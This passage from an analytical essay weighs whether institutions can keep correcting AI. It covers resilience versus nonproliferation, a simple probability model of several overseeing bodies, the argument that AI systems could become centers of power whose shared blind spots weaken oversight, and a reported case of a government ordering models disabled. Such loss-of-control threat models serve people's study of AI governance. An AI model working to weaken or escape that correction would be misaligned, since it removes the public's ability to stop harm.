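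### Can institutions keep correcting AI?

If the danger depends so much on correction, one response is to make people better at it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI a transformative technology but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless people reform drug testing. They think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They regard alignment as only one of many defences. The most neglected, in their view, is resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

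In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) compare nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands, with resilience, which spreads defences across society. Nonproliferation has worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match the leading models within months. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They also concede that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who can do harm without waiting for organisations to change.

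The correction model supports spreading the defences. Suppose that five bodies could each stop a harmful process at the utility: its managers, a regulator, the courts, an insurer and the farmers' association. If each independently has a 0.1 chance of doing so every month, the process lasts six months with probability

0.9^(5 × 6) ≈ 4%

With only one such body, the probability was 53%.

The opposing view is that this protection disappears once AI systems run the institutions that are supposed to provide it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some advanced AI systems have become "de facto centers of power" that shape information and coordinate behaviour, and are no longer just instruments of existing institutions. If the regulator, the courts and the insurer all rely on the model that runs the utility, they may share its blind spots, as critics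 copied from one model do, and the 4% could rise back towards 53% or beyond even if no part of the network acts to protect itself.

In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) say that correction is already failing. They think that destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, that institutions have to learn to handle the destructive ones, and that society can no longer do this consistently.

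Kapoor and colleagues can reply that institutions won't hand over their work to AI overnight, which leaves time for reform. But reforms are organisational changes too, and may be just as slow. Kapoor and Narayanan blame sclerosis in the US federal government for some of the reluctance to invest in resilience. The disagreement depends largely on whether institutions reform before they come to depend on AI, and nobody has measured either well.

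Correction can still be fast. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled both for every customer within hours. This was possible because one company ran the models and its customers could manage without them. The same order would be much harder to give if hospitals and water utilities could no longer operate without the models, and it would not affect copies running on other people's computers.

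A utility could check how dependent on AI it has become by having staff run the pumps without it for a week every year. If they could do it in March 2027 but not in March 2028, the chance of correcting a future failure would have fallen, even if the AI had worked perfectly in between.
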